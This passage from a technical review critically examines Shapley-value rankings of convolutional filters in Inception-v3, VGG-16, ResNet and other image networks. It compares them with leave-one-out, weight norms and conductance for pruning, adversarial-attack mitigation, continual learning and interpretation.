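For the inputs 3 and 7, A contributes 2, B contributes 0 and C contributes 5, for a total of 7. D is useless because its outgoing weight is zero, but neither the weight norm nor APoZ includes that weight. The weight norm is also sensitive to rescaling, so it gives A and B different scores although they are equally useful.

Gradient-based scores fail for another reason. The network makes no errors, and the slope of a squared error is zero when the error is zero, so slightly changing any unit barely affects the loss. Even necessary units therefore appear useless by these scores.

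We calculate the leave-one-out scores using x1 and x2 drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 10, with mean squared error as the loss. We remove a unit by setting its response to zero.

- Without C, the error is (x1 + x2)/2. The average square of x1 + x2 is 10² + 16.67 = 116.67 (the squared mean plus the variance), and a quarter of that is 29.17.
- Without A, the error is (x2 - x1)/2 when x2 is larger and zero otherwise. The average square of x2 - x1 is 16.67, half of which comes from cases where x2 is larger. A quarter of that half is 2.08.
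- Without B, the loss is also 2.08, by symmetry, and without D it is zero.

These scores add up to 33.33. If we remove all four units, the network always outputs zero and the loss is the average square of the larger number, which is 50. The missing 16.67 must come from interactions. A and B never respond to the same input, so they do not interact. The pairs A with C and B with C are symmetrical and account for 8.33 each. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally between the two units, so A and B get 2.08 + 4.17 = 6.25 each and C gets 29.17 + 4.17 + 4.17 = 37.5. The total is 50 and D gets zero, as Ancona and colleagues also report.

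Leave-one-out and Shapley values both rank C first, A and B equal, and D last. Interactions change only the sizes of the scores. C scores 14 times as much as A by leave-one-out and 6 times as much by Shapley value.

Ancona and colleagues set four requirements for a good score: D gets zero, A and B get equal scores, A, B and C all get nonzero scores, and C ranks above A and B. They report that only the Shapley value meets all four, but they compared it only with the weight norm, APoZ and two gradient scores. Leave-one-out, which they did not include, also meets all four. The example is a good argument for scoring units by removing them, but it gives no reason to average over many sub-networks.

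### Interactions that depend on the metric and the replacement

A and C interact because squaring makes a large error count for more than two small ones, not because either filter can replace the other. Removing both produces an error equal to the sum of their separate errors. If we measure the average size of the error instead of its square, removing A, B or C alone gives an error of 0.83, 0.83 or 5, and removing all three gives 6.67, the exact sum. The interactions then disappear, and leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are identical. This supports the view of Il Idrissi and colleagues that the choice of V matters more than the rule for dividing it.

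Replacing responses with their mean instead of zero changes the interactions again, even with squared error:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, zero | 2.08 | 2.08 | 29.17 | 0 | 33.33 |
| Shapley value, zero | 6.25 | 6.25 | 37.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out, mean | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4.17 | 0 | 6.94 |
| Shapley value, mean | 0.69 | 0.69 | 4.17 | 0 | 5.56 |

When the replacement is the mean, C no longer interacts with A or B, so its two scores are equal. A and B, which do not interact when the replacement is zero, become perfectly complementary, so removing both has the same effect, 1.39, as removing either one. Whether two units count as independent or complementary can therefore depend on the replacement value as well as the network. The order of the four units is still the same in every row.

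## The Inception-v3 experiment

The invented networks show that a Shapley ranking can do better or worse than the alternatives, depending on how the filters interact. Ghorbani and Zou ran their main test on Inception-v3, where nobody knows the interactions in advance. They removed filters from the top of a ranking without retraining the network and measured how far its performance fell.

### Overall accuracy

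In the first part of the test, V was overall accuracy on ImageNet. Half of the 50,000 validation images were used to estimate the Shapley values of all 17,216 filters, and the other half to measure how much accuracy fell when the highest-ranked filters were removed.

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 by Shapley value | 38% |
| Top 20 by Shapley value | 8% |
| Top 30 by Shapley value | chance |
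| 20 random filters | no change |

With 25,000 test images, the standard error of these accuracies is at most about 0.3 percentage points, so luck in the choice of test images cannot explain the drops. Random removals break this network after about 1,700 filters, an average loss of roughly 0.04 points of accuracy per filter. Removing the ten highest-ranked filters lowers accuracy by an average of 3.6 points per filter, more than 80 times as much.

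However, 20 random filters are an easy baseline to beat. Ghorbani and Zou found that the 100 highest-ranked filters tend to be in early layers, which are small. The first five convolutional layers of Inception-v3 have only 400 filters in total, so a random draw of 20 from the whole network includes, on average, half a filter from those layers. Removing one of the 32 filters in the first layer affects everything the network computes afterwards, whereas later stages have hundreds of filters in parallel. Part of the ranking's success may therefore come from picking the right layers, which a much simpler rule could also do. A better baseline would remove the same number of filters from each layer as the ranking does, but choose them at random.

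An earlier version of the paper had a second baseline, in which removing the 20 filters with the largest average activation also did not significantly reduce accuracy. The published version by Ghorbani and Zou mentions only the random filters. The omitted baseline adds little, because the removal is meant to preserve a filter's average response. Removing a filter that responds strongly but steadily can therefore be almost harmless, even if its average activation is large.

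More seriously, the paper reports no leave-one-out result for overall accuracy, the measure on which leave-one-out was most likely to do well. If the effects of the top ten filters simply add up, removing one of them alone should lower accuracy by an average of 3.6 points, or 900 of 25,000 images, which leave-one-out would easily detect. If the filters compensate for one another, single removals would do much less damage, and leave-one-out might miss them. Scoring every filter this way on 25,000 images takes about 3.4 million batches of 128 images. The Shapley estimate needed at least as many, since 3,000 random orders with up to 1,500 removals each come to 4.5 million. The drop from 74% to 8% is therefore good evidence that the network depends heavily on a few filters and that the Shapley ranking finds them, but not that leave-one-out would miss them.

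### The value that replaces a response

Ghorbani and Zou describe removing a filter as fixing its output at its mean. Their published script for the Shapley calculation, *cb_run.py*, works slightly differently. It sets the filter's weights and stored mean m to zero and its stored spread s to 1, but leaves the learned offset b unchanged. The batch normalisation step then outputs b for every image, as it would if the script had replaced the filter's response with its usual mean before normalisation.

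Because the ReLU comes after this step, the removal changes the average signal to the next layer, contrary to the paper's description. Suppose the offset b is 0 and the normalised response follows a bell curve with a spread of 1. The ReLU turns the negative half into zeros, so the next layer normally receives about 0.4 on average. After the removal, it receives 0. For any filter with an offset of zero or less, the script in effect replaces the filter's final output with zero.

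This way of removing filters puts the response norm at a disadvantage. If we measure the norm after normalisation, a large b makes it large, but removing the filter leaves b in place, so that part of the norm is unrelated to the damage. If we measure it before normalisation, it includes the mean m, which the network then subtracts. The paper does not specify whether the norm was measured before or after normalisation. Leave-one-out and Shapley values avoid the problem as long as the scoring and the test use the same kind of removal.

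### Recall for a single class

The two norms and leave-one-out appear only in the second part of the test, where V is the recall for one class. Ghorbani and Zou report results for four classes: carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell. Each class had 25 images for scoring the filters and another 25 for testing the ranking. To find filters that matter mainly for one class, they first excluded the 20% of filters with the highest Shapley values for overall accuracy, which left about 13,770 candidates.

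Removing the top 40 of these caused what they call a dramatic decline in recall for the class but left overall accuracy intact. Some of the filters responded to patterns that a person could recognise. One of the most important for zebras responded to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responded to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them.

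Ghorbani and Zou say they compare the Shapley ranking with four alternatives but name only three: the weight norm, the response norm and leave-one-out. The fourth must be a random ranking, which one of the published reviews of their paper lists among the baselines. They plot recall curves for the alternatives and conclude that the Shapley ranking is more effective overall, but their text gives no recall values for them.

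The same reviewer called these baselines "rather weak", because one is random and the two norms do not measure how the network uses a filter's response. The weight norm is further limited here because it gives the same list of 40 filters for all four classes. Leave-one-out is the only one of the four baselines that uses the same V as the Shapley value, so it is the most important comparison for studying interactions between filters.

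Ghorbani and Zou do not specify whether they also excluded the 20% from the alternative rankings, and the interpretation of the comparison depends partly on this. If they didn't, the alternatives could include filters that the whole network depends on, and removing those would hurt the recognition of carousels along with everything else. The Shapley ranking would then have won without access to those filters. If they did, each alternative lost the filters on which it agreed with the Shapley ranking for overall accuracy. This would hurt the weight norm most, since it cannot identify which of the remaining filters matter for a particular class.

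The published code does not settle the matter. Ghorbani and Zou's instructions cover only the Shapley calculation, which uses *cb_run.py* and *cb_aggregate.py*, and neither script contains the exclusion or any of the baseline rankings. An earlier version of the paper describes ranking the filters by class recall directly, so the exclusion may be a later addition.

The exclusion also makes two of the findings less surprising. Overall accuracy was likely to stay high after the removals because the filters that matter most for it had been excluded, and because losing a single class barely changes it. The authors also report that class-specific filters are more common in deeper layers. This fits the usual view that early layers detect general features, but the exclusion probably contributed to the result by taking out a disproportionate share of early filters.

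### Twenty-five images

Ties also affect leave-one-out most in the class test. The paper does not give the number of images used to compute the leave-one-out scores. If it was the same 25, most filters probably tied at zero, and arbitrary tie-breaking may have determined part of the top 40.

The Shapley estimate had no more images than leave-one-out. When a class has 25 scoring images, *cb_run.py* can use all of them in every measurement, so the measurements differ only in which other filters are missing. Averaging the measurements still breaks ties, so a Shapley ranking could beat leave-one-out on these classes even if no filter had a substitute.

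A simple experiment could show whether finer measurement or interactions contribute more to the Shapley ranking's advantage. *cb_run.py* has an option to use the average log-probability of the correct label as V, which would remove almost all the ties from leave-one-out. If leave-one-out then did about as well as the Shapley ranking, most of the advantage would come from finer measurement. If it still did much worse, interactions would be the more likely cause.

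The small number of test images also limits what the curves can show. At a recall of 50%, the standard error with 25 images is 10 percentage points, so a gap of one or two images (4 or 8 points) between two curves means very little. Averaging over all four classes would reduce the standard error to about 5 points. The authors call the classes representative but do not explain how they chose these four from a thousand.

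### Comparison with neuron conductance

Ghorbani and Zou also compared their ranking with neuron conductance, a score based on gradients that Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced in 2018. It starts from a reference image, such as a black one, and changes it in small steps into the real image. At each step, a program multiplies the change in a unit's response by the slope of the network's output with respect to that response:

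```
conductance of a unit = sum over all steps of

      slope of the output         change in the response
    with respect to the unit  ×      during the step
```

For a filter, we add the results for all the positions in its response. Ghorbani and Zou used 50 steps.

Suppose the responses of two filters, A and B, both rise from 0 to 10 as the image appears. The next layer adds them and outputs the sum, capped at 10. During the first half of the steps, the sum is below 10, the slope is 1, and each response rises by 5. After that, the output stays at 10 and the slope is zero, so each filter has a conductance of 5. A gradient estimate based only on the finished image would score both filters at zero, because the slope there is zero. Leave-one-out with zero as the replacement also scores them at zero, because either filter can supply the full 10 by itself. The Shapley value is 5 for each,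 the same as the conductance.

So conductance can also give credit to redundant filters. The reviewer who called the other baselines weak added that, according to its inventors, conductance shares the null-player, symmetry and additivity properties with Shapley values. Ghorbani and Zou object that gradient-based scores reflect only interactions between neurons in nearby layers. If the Shapley ranking does better than conductance, interactions across distant layers could be the reason, but so could many other differences between the two scores.

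The results favour the Shapley ranking in every comparison they report.

| | Shapley value | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to bring overall accuracy to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Carousel recall after removing 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Carousel recall after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on the balanced set of faces (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to stop the attack | 16 | 20 |
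| Accuracy on clean images after stopping the attack (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

The carousel figures are the paper's only numerical comparison of two scores on class recall. A recall of 20% is 5 of the 25 test images, and 64% is 16. If we treat the two measurements as independent, the 44-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points, and the 32-point gap after 20 removals has one of about 11. Luck with the test images is therefore unlikely to explain either gap. The figures come from a single class, though, and the authors do not specify whether the exclusion of the top 20% also applied to conductance.

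The reviewer objected that, in the comparison on overall accuracy, the Shapley values used 25,000 images and the conductance scores only 100, fewer than one per class. The authors answered that the original work on conductance also used 100 images, and that the two calculations took about the same amount of computation. They also tried 200 images, and the number of removals needed fell from 59 to 57. This is weak reassurance, because 200 images can cover at most 200 of the 1,000 classes. The objection does not apply to the carousel comparison, where both methods used 25 images.

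The reviewer pointed to a faster way of computing conductance, and the authors replied that it took no less computation than their own method. That is doubtful too, because a single backward pass gives the slopes for every filter at once. Fifty steps on each of 25,000 images should take about 1.25 million passes, far fewer than the 46 million that Ghorbani and Zou report for 100 images.

Conductance is also less closely related to what the test measures. It is computed from how an output of the network changes as the image changes, whereas the test replaces responses with constants and counts correct answers. The Shapley values are computed with the same kind of removal and the same V as the test. This is an advantage for anyone who plans to delete filters, but leave-one-out shares it, so it does not come from averaging over sub-networks.

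### Removing the filters that an attacker exploits

The last two rows of the table come from the experiment with an attacker. The attack changed each image imperceptibly, by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, to make Inception-v3 give a randomly chosen wrong answer. V was the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images. Removing the 16 filters with the highest Shapley values cut the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%.

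These filters are mostly different from those that matter for ordinary accuracy. The rank correlation between the two sets of Shapley values was only 0.3, which helps confirm that the ranking depends on the choice of V.

The comparison of clean accuracy, 67% against 53.2%, is harder to interpret. Subtracting clean accuracy in V lowers the Shapley ranking of filters that the network needs to classify clean images. The paper does not explain whether or how the conductance scores took clean accuracy into account. If they measured only a filter's part in the attack, some of the difference would come from the choice of V.

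The repair is limited, as the authors acknowledge, because an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack on the modified network. Attacks created on other networks succeeded 37% less often than before on average, which the authors describe as robustness to black-box attacks. The reviewer considered this term potentially misleading because it normally covers attackers who can send images to the model and see its answers, and the experiment does not seem to include any such attack.

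### Interactions as the explanation

The abstract attributes the success of the Shapley ranking to "accounting for interactions across neurons". To support this, the experiment would have to identify important filters that leave-one-out misses because other filters compensate for their removal. The paper does not report how many filters the rankings have in common. The top 40 by Shapley value and the top 40 by leave-one-out might share 35 filters and differ in five whose removal is very damaging, or they might share none, and the recall curves could look the same. The claim that leave-one-out missed certain filters is therefore an inference from the curves.

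Another reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper asked how the most important filters were related and whether they were in the same layer. The authors pointed to their chart of how many top filters each layer contains, which answers the question about layers but does not show that any two filters interact. A direct test would pair each filter that has a high Shapley value and a low leave-one-out score with other candidates, and look for pairs whose joint removal does more damage than the sum of the single removals.

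There is also reason to doubt that redundant filters explain much of the result. Inception-v3's performance collapses after it loses a tenth of its filters, and in such a network the Shapley value assigns very little credit to a redundant pair. Any advantage the Shapley value has over leave-one-out seems more likely to come from interaction between a filter and the general damage around it.

The reviewer who asked about the top filters also found it strange that the authors score filters individually but judge the ranking by removing a whole set. If the aim is to find a damaging set, a program could search for one directly. The authors replied that they knew of few principled ways to do this and pointed to their results against conductance. One simple method is to recompute the leave-one-out scores after every removal, which takes about 516,000 measurements of V to find 30 filters. This would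 reveal a filter whose importance appears only after its substitute is removed, but it could still miss a redundant pair if neither filter ever scores high enough to be removed first.

The steep fall in Inception-v3 may also be partly due to its training, in which case another network of the same size might not depend so heavily on 30 filters. Comparing leave-one-out and Shapley rankings on networks trained with and without dropout could help test whether the Shapley advantage comes from redundancy. If it does, the advantage should be larger in the networks trained with dropout.

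Ghorbani and Zou found that SqueezeNet, which they used for gender recognition, broke down after about a fifth of its filters were removed at random, twice the share for Inception-v3. The architecture may not be the reason, since the SqueezeNet task had two possible answers and the Inception-v3 task had a thousand.

Two reviewers of Ghorbani and Zou's paper asked whether the ranking could also identify filters to delete for compression, and one requested a comparison with scores designed for that purpose. Ghorbani and Zou replied that compression was a separate application and outside the paper's scope. In their summary of the reviews, the editors noted "weak but unanimous support" for publication and said that more comparison with other methods would be beneficial. All the removals on Inception-v3 start from the top of a ranking, so they don't show how well the Shapley value orders the filters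 at the bottom.

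## The comparison in other image networks, with and without retraining

Most tests on other image networks delete the lowest-ranked filters, because the aim is to compress the network. Some measure the damage immediately, while others first retrain the network, which lets the remaining filters compensate. The Shapley ranking has a clear advantage over simpler scores when the network is not retrained, but after retraining the advantage is usually smaller and harder to attribute to the ranking.

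### Deleting the lowest-ranked filters without retraining

Ancona and colleagues took a VGG-16 with 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tested each layer separately. They deleted the layer's filters one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and recorded the test loss after each deletion. They ran the same test on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The table gives the average rise in loss over all deletions in all layers, so lower is better.

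| Score | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (adjusted) | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| L1 weight norm | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Gradient estimate of removal | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Random order | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| APoZ | 0.30 | 0.56 |

On Fashion-MNIST, ranking filters by weight norm caused about a third less damage than a random order, and ranking them by Shapley value caused more than 60% less. On CIFAR-10, the weight norm and both gradient scores were no better than chance, given that the result for a random order varied by 0.01 between runs. Li and colleagues found the weight norm clearly better than chance in most layers of the same architecture, so its usefulness may depend on the details of training.

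The average includes every deletion until the layer is empty, so it depends on the whole ranking, not just the bottom. Suppose a layer can lose 80% of its filters without raising the loss, and the loss is then 2 points higher throughout the remaining deletions. The average rise is 0.4, all of it from deletions in the top fifth of the ranking. A better order among those top filters would lower the average, although few engineers would prune that far. Large layers also have more weight in the average. Six of VGG-16's layers have 512 filters each and together hold 3,072 of its 4,224 filters, so they supply nearly three-quarters of the measurements.

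The Shapley value is particularly well suited to this test because it gives equal weight to sub-networks of every size, just as the average rise in loss gives equal weight to every stage of a layer's deletion.

Ancona and colleagues did not include leave-one-out, so their results cannot show how much of the Shapley ranking's advantage comes from averaging over sub-networks. The nearest substitute is the gradient estimate, but it can be far from the true effect of removing a filter completely, so its poor result on CIFAR-10 does not show that leave-one-out would also fail. The Shapley ranking also used the mean plus two standard deviations across images, and a fair test would give leave-one-out the same adjustment.

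In a second experiment, they deleted a fixed share of the filters in each layer, which is closer to what an engineer does and tests the bottom of the ranking more directly. They used two versions of VGG-16, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet and then adapted to CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They computed the scores from only 100 images of each test set and measured accuracy on the rest. They then pruned one layer after another without retraining, but skipped the first four convolutional layers, which have so few filters that deleting them saves little computation.

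The Shapley ranking kept accuracy highest for cuts of 25% and 50% on CIFAR-10 and of 20% and 40% on CUB-200. No other method was consistently second. The gradient estimate came second on CUB-200 but was only average on CIFAR-10. Random deletion came second for the smaller cut on CIFAR-10, ahead of the weight norm, but did poorly on CUB-200. With the smaller cuts, accuracy held up well at first and then fell quickly over the last four layers to be pruned.

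The result on CUB-200 is surprisingly good for a sample of this size. A hundred images can include at most half of the 200 species, so the scores contained no direct information about how the filters affect the rest. A plausible explanation is that filters useful for some birds are useful for most. The calculation was also quick, taking between 4 and 22 seconds to score a layer of the CIFAR-10 network on a single graphics card, with five random orders and 100 images.

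### Comparing rankings with the best possible sets

Adamczewski and colleagues did include leave-one-out, in a network small enough for them to find the best sets of filters by trying every possibility. They used a reduced version of LeNet-5, an early network for recognising handwritten digits, with 10 filters in its first convolutional layer and 20 in its second. For each set size from one to five, they looked for the filters that preserved the most accuracy when they kept only those in the layer, which tests the top of a ranking. They also looked for the filters they could remove with the smallest loss of accuracy, which tests the bottom.

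They used the Jaccard index to measure how well a ranking matched these sets. The index is the number of filters that two sets share divided by the number of distinct filters across both. If the best set of three is filters 1, 4 and 7 and the ranking picks 1, 4 and 9, the sets share two of four distinct filters, so the index is 0.5. They combined the results for the five sizes, giving more weight to larger sets. A perfect match at every size gives a combined score of 1.

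| | Keep, 10 filters | Keep, 20 filters | Remove, 10 filters | Remove, 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.702 | 0.332 | 0.916 | 0.330 |
| Removal of up to three filters together | 0.584 | 0.332 | 0.878 | 0.364 |
| Shapley value, regression | 0.678 | 0.398 | 0.916 | 0.330 |
| Shapley value, random orders | 0.676 | 0.452 | 0.918 | 0.372 |
| Shapley value, exact | 0.688 | – | 0.944 | – |
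| Best fixed ranking | 0.874 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.740 |

The best fixed ranking scores below 1 in three columns because the best set of one size does not always contain the best set of a smaller size. Computing the exact Shapley value requires evaluating 1,024 sub-networks for the smaller layer and about a million for the larger one, where Adamczewski and colleagues only estimated it.

In the layer with 10 filters, leave-one-out did about as well as the exact Shapley value. It was slightly better at choosing filters to keep and slightly worse at choosing filters to remove, but neither difference means much. If the weights add up to 1, a single wrong choice lowers the result by at least 0.067, so a figure of 0.944 must be an average over several trials. The paper doesn't report how many trials there were or how much their results varied.

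In the layer with 20 filters, the Shapley estimate from random orders beat leave-one-out in both tasks, by 0.12 for filters to keep and by 0.04 for filters to remove. The regression estimate beat leave-one-out only for filters to keep. Adamczewski and colleagues suggest that a small layer has less redundancy, so the effect of removing a single filter resembles that filter's overall role. They argue that filters interact more in a larger layer, and that only measurements on larger groups can detect those interactions.

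Leave-one-out's figures fall partly because picking the right filters out of 20 is harder than picking them out of 10. A random ranking would score about 0.25 in the smaller layer and 0.12 in the larger one. The next table rescales the results so that a random ranking scores 0 and the best fixed ranking scores 1.

| | Keep, 10 filters | Keep, 20 filters | Remove, 10 filters | Remove, 20 filters |
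|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Shapley value, random orders | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

As conjectured, leave-one-out got much worse at identifying filters to keep in the larger layer, while the Shapley estimate did not. But both got much worse at identifying filters to remove, which is what matters for compression.

A detail in the first table also counts against the conjecture. If leave-one-out fails because of redundant pairs and triples, removing up to three filters together should help a lot. In the larger layer, it made no difference when choosing which filters to keep, and only a small difference when choosing which to remove. The interactions may involve larger groups, or the layers may differ for another reason. One is the network's first layer and the other its second, so position could matter as much as size.

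The Jaccard index can also mislead when filters are redundant. If two filters are interchangeable and the best set to remove contains one of them, a ranking that picks the other counts as wrong, although the network's accuracy is the same. Lower figures in a more redundant layer may therefore partly reflect such swaps. Reporting the network's accuracy after removing each chosen set, alongside the overlap, would reveal this.

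### How retraining reduces the difference

Pruning usually ends with retraining, or fine-tuning, which adjusts the remaining weights. If a remaining filter can learn to do what a deleted one did, it matters much less which filter is deleted. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Random Pruning* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) compared several pruning criteria in image classification and object detection. According to Ancona and colleagues, it found that with enough data and training time the networks recovered equally well whatever the criterion, even random selection.

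Ancona and colleagues also found that the gap between the scores shrank as they used more data for fine-tuning. They therefore recommend the Shapley value mainly when the original training data are unavailable or the network has to learn a new task from few examples.

*An Effective Information Theoretic Framework for Channel Pruning* (Chen and Wang, 2024) compares three criteria for pruning ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, with fine-tuning after pruning. Accuracy was 92.60% with Shapley values and 92.55% with the rank of the response (the number of independent rows in its grid of numbers), a difference of 5 of the 10,000 test images. Accuracy with the third criterion, the entropy of the response, was 91.17%, so fine-tuning did not make all three criteria equally good.

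Other choices in the procedure had larger effects than the choice between Shapley values and rank. Chen and Wang usually set the share of filters to delete separately for each layer, based on the information in its responses. When they deleted the same share from every layer, still choosing the filters by Shapley value, accuracy was 0.14 to 0.48 points lower. Recomputing the Shapley values after each round of fine-tuning did not reliably help. In 12 comparisons on six networks, the original values gave the more accurate network eight times and the updated values four times.

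Chen and Wang also compared their ResNet-110 results with those of two other pruning methods, one based on the L2 weight norm and the other on the geometric median. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after pruning and retraining.

| Calculations left | Shapley value | Geometric median | L2 weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.75% | 93.75% | 93.75% |
| 60% | 93.78% | 93.50% | 92.50% |
| 40% | 93.51% | 92.50% | 91.80% |
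| 20% | 90.82% | 91.82% | 89.20% |
| 10% | 87.05% | 88.75% | 84.76% |

The Shapley method beat the L2 norm at each of these levels of pruning, but lost to the geometric median when only 20% or 10% of the calculations were left. The geometric median and the L2 norm differ by 4 points in the last row, yet they ranked filters almost identically in most of the layers that Huang and colleagues examined. If that also holds for ResNet-110, most of the 4 points must come from parts of the methods other than the ranking criterion. The same could be true of the Shapley method's 2.3-point lead over the L2 norm.

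Comparisons with published results generally have this problem, because each research group has its own procedure for training and for dividing the cuts among layers. Adamczewski and colleagues list many such results next to their own. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they report an error rate of 25.20% with Shapley values, compared with 25.39% for a method based on the L2 norm.

The amount of pruning behind these two error rates is unclear. Adamczewski and colleagues report compression figures of 58.27 for the Shapley network and 58.2 for the L2 network, and describe higher figures as more compression. But Chen and Wang list the same L2 result as a 41.8% cut in calculations, so 58.2 must be the percentage left. If 58.27 is also the percentage left, the two networks are almost equally compressed and their error rates differ by only 0.19 points. If it is the percentage removed, the Shapley network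 has a slightly lower error rate with far fewer calculations.

### Object detection on COCO

The largest reported advantage over the weight norm after fine-tuning is in object detection. Chen and Wang pruned four detectors, networks that locate and label objects in photographs, and tested them on COCO, a standard collection with 80 kinds of object. They ranked all of a network's filters in a single list and deleted the lowest-ranked one at each step while training continued. Once the deletions had halved the network's calculations, they fine-tuned it. This again tests the bottom of the ranking, although the order changes as the network learns.

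The performance measure was mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. The Shapley ranking beat the L2 norm by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

| Detector | Before pruning | L2 weight norm | Shapley value | Shapley value without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 36.5 | 35.4 | 37.3 | 35.6 |
| FSAF | 37.4 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 35.9 |
| ATSS | 38.1 | 35.3 | 38.6 | 36.5 |
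| PAA | 39.0 | 37.7 | 39.7 | 37.7 |

The last column, taken from another table in the same paper, shows that this advantage depends heavily on adjusting each filter's score for the number of parameters that deleting it would save. The figures that Chen and Wang compare with the L2 norm are identical to those for the adjusted Shapley values. Without the adjustment, the Shapley ranking was at most 0.2 points better than the L2 norm on three detectors, and 1.2 points better on ATSS.

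The paper does not specify whether the L2 scores received the same adjustment. If they did not, the adjustment probably accounts for most of the difference. The L2 norm is especially likely to need one because the method ranks all layers in a single list.

The paper's comparison with another score supports this interpretation. Without the adjustment for parameters, Fisher information, which estimates a filter's importance from gradients, did better than Shapley values on all four detectors, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. When both scores were adjusted, Shapley values did better by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The adjustment raised the Shapley results by about 2 points, which is more than the difference between the two scores.

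The adjusted Shapley versions also did better than the original detectors, despite using half the calculations. The most likely reason is that training continued during and after pruning. This is another sign that the final figures measure the whole procedure, including the ranking.

It is also unclear which V Chen and Wang used. They describe the Shapley value in one place as a filter's contribution to reducing the loss, and in another as its contribution to the output of its layer. Like the response norm, a score based only on the layer's output would not account for later layers.

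The same paper applies Shapley pruning to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. On CIFAR-10, DeiT-B lost 0.49 points of accuracy after a 47.8% cut in calculations, and ViT-B/16 lost 1.51 points after a 51.1% cut. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, DeiT-B lost 1.81 points and ViT-B/16 lost 3.46. Chen and Wang did not prune these transformers with any other score, so the results show that Shapley pruning works on them, but not whether it works better than pruning by weight norm.

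### Freezing the highest-ranked filters

Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, use the top of the ranking to reduce forgetting in a network that learns several tasks in sequence. Such a network tends to forget earlier tasks because training on a new task changes the weights that the old ones need. After each task, Vahedifar et al. compute Shapley values with the sampling method of Ghorbani and Zou and freeze the highest-ranked filters. Later tasks can use the frozen filters but cannot change them.

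The tests used ResNet-18. The nearest competing method was Winning SubNetworks, which also protects part of the network but learns which weights to select during training. On CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks, the Shapley method reached 79.76% accuracy and Winning SubNetworks reached 64.00% when each could use half of the network per task. With a limit of 3%, they reached 71.74% and 59.65%. Neither method lost any accuracy on earlier tasks.

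The methods differ in more than their choice of what to protect, so this comparison does not isolate the contribution of the Shapley ranking, although Vahedifar and colleagues claim it does. One method freezes entire filters after training on a task, while the other selects individual weights during training. An experiment that isolated the ranking would keep everything else the same and freeze an equal number of filters chosen by weight norm, response norm, leave-one-out or at random. The paper does not compare its ranking with any of these alternatives.

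It does compare three ways of estimating the Shapley values. In a harder test on CIFAR-100, where the network is not given the task an image belongs to, accuracy was 54.92% with plain sampling, 54.84% with truncation added, and 54.70% with both truncation and the bandit method. The complete run took 97 minutes with plain sampling and 62 minutes with both shortcuts. With both shortcuts, the scores varied more than twice as much between runs, but accuracy fell by only 0.22 points, about the same as its standard deviation.

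Vahedifar and colleagues attribute this small loss to a stable ranking. Another possibility is that accuracy does not depend much on which filters the method freezes. Accuracy collapsed when they froze no filters, which shows that protecting filters matters but is consistent with both explanations. Freezing randomly chosen filters would distinguish between them.

### Scores for a single prediction

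The rankings so far average over many images. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues instead look for the neurons responsible for a network's answer to a single image. They compare two gradient-based scores. The first is Molchanov and colleagues' gradient estimate of the effect of removing one neuron, applied to the network's output instead of its loss. The second multiplies a neuron's response by the average slope of the output over 50 steps as the response grows from zero to its actual value. This approximates the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for quantities that change continuously.

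They argue that a small sub-network can reproduce the original answer without containing the right neurons. To demonstrate this, they designed a pruning method that avoids removing neurons with a response of zero. When the method kept 10% of VGG-16, about 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive in the intact network on the 1,000 ImageNet pictures tested. They became active only because the method had removed other neurons. The sub-network's answer therefore depended largely on neurons that had played no part in the original one.

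This problem cannot arise when Shapley values are computed within one layer and removed neurons are set to zero. Khakzar and colleagues prove that a neuron with a response of zero then has a Shapley value of zero, because setting its response to zero changes nothing and removing other neurons in the same layer does not affect its response. The proof does not extend to ranking filters across the whole network. If we remove an earlier filter whose signal was keeping a neuron's sum below zero, the neuron may become active and change the network's answer. It can then receive a nonzero Shapley value for an image on which it is normally inactive.

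Khakzar and colleagues tested the score based on single removals and the one based on Shapley values by using each to select neurons and then tracing which pixels affected those neurons. They removed the most important pixels from the images, retrained the network on what was left and measured how far its accuracy fell. They used a ResNet-8 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for photographs of birds. Both scores did about as well as GradCAM, an established method for highlighting the important parts of an image.

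Averaging therefore brought no clear benefit in this test, but the evidence about filter rankings is indirect because the experiment removes pixels instead of neurons. Two different selections of neurons can depend on many of the same pixels. The selections differed mainly in earlier layers. The Shapley approximation also shrinks responses gradually and never measures the network with some neurons missing and others intact, so it can miss interactions that appear only when particular neurons are absent.

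## Choosing a score and checking the ranking it gives

Anyone who needs a ranking has to decide how much computation to use, then check whether the ranking is good.

### What the scores cost

The two norms take almost no compute. On Inception-v3, leave-one-out takes 17,217 measurements of V, while Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley run took about 4.5 million (the paper prints 45 million), each on a batch of 128 images. That run used 100 machines for 21 hours. At that speed, the same machines could compute leave-one-out with one batch per filter in about five minutes.

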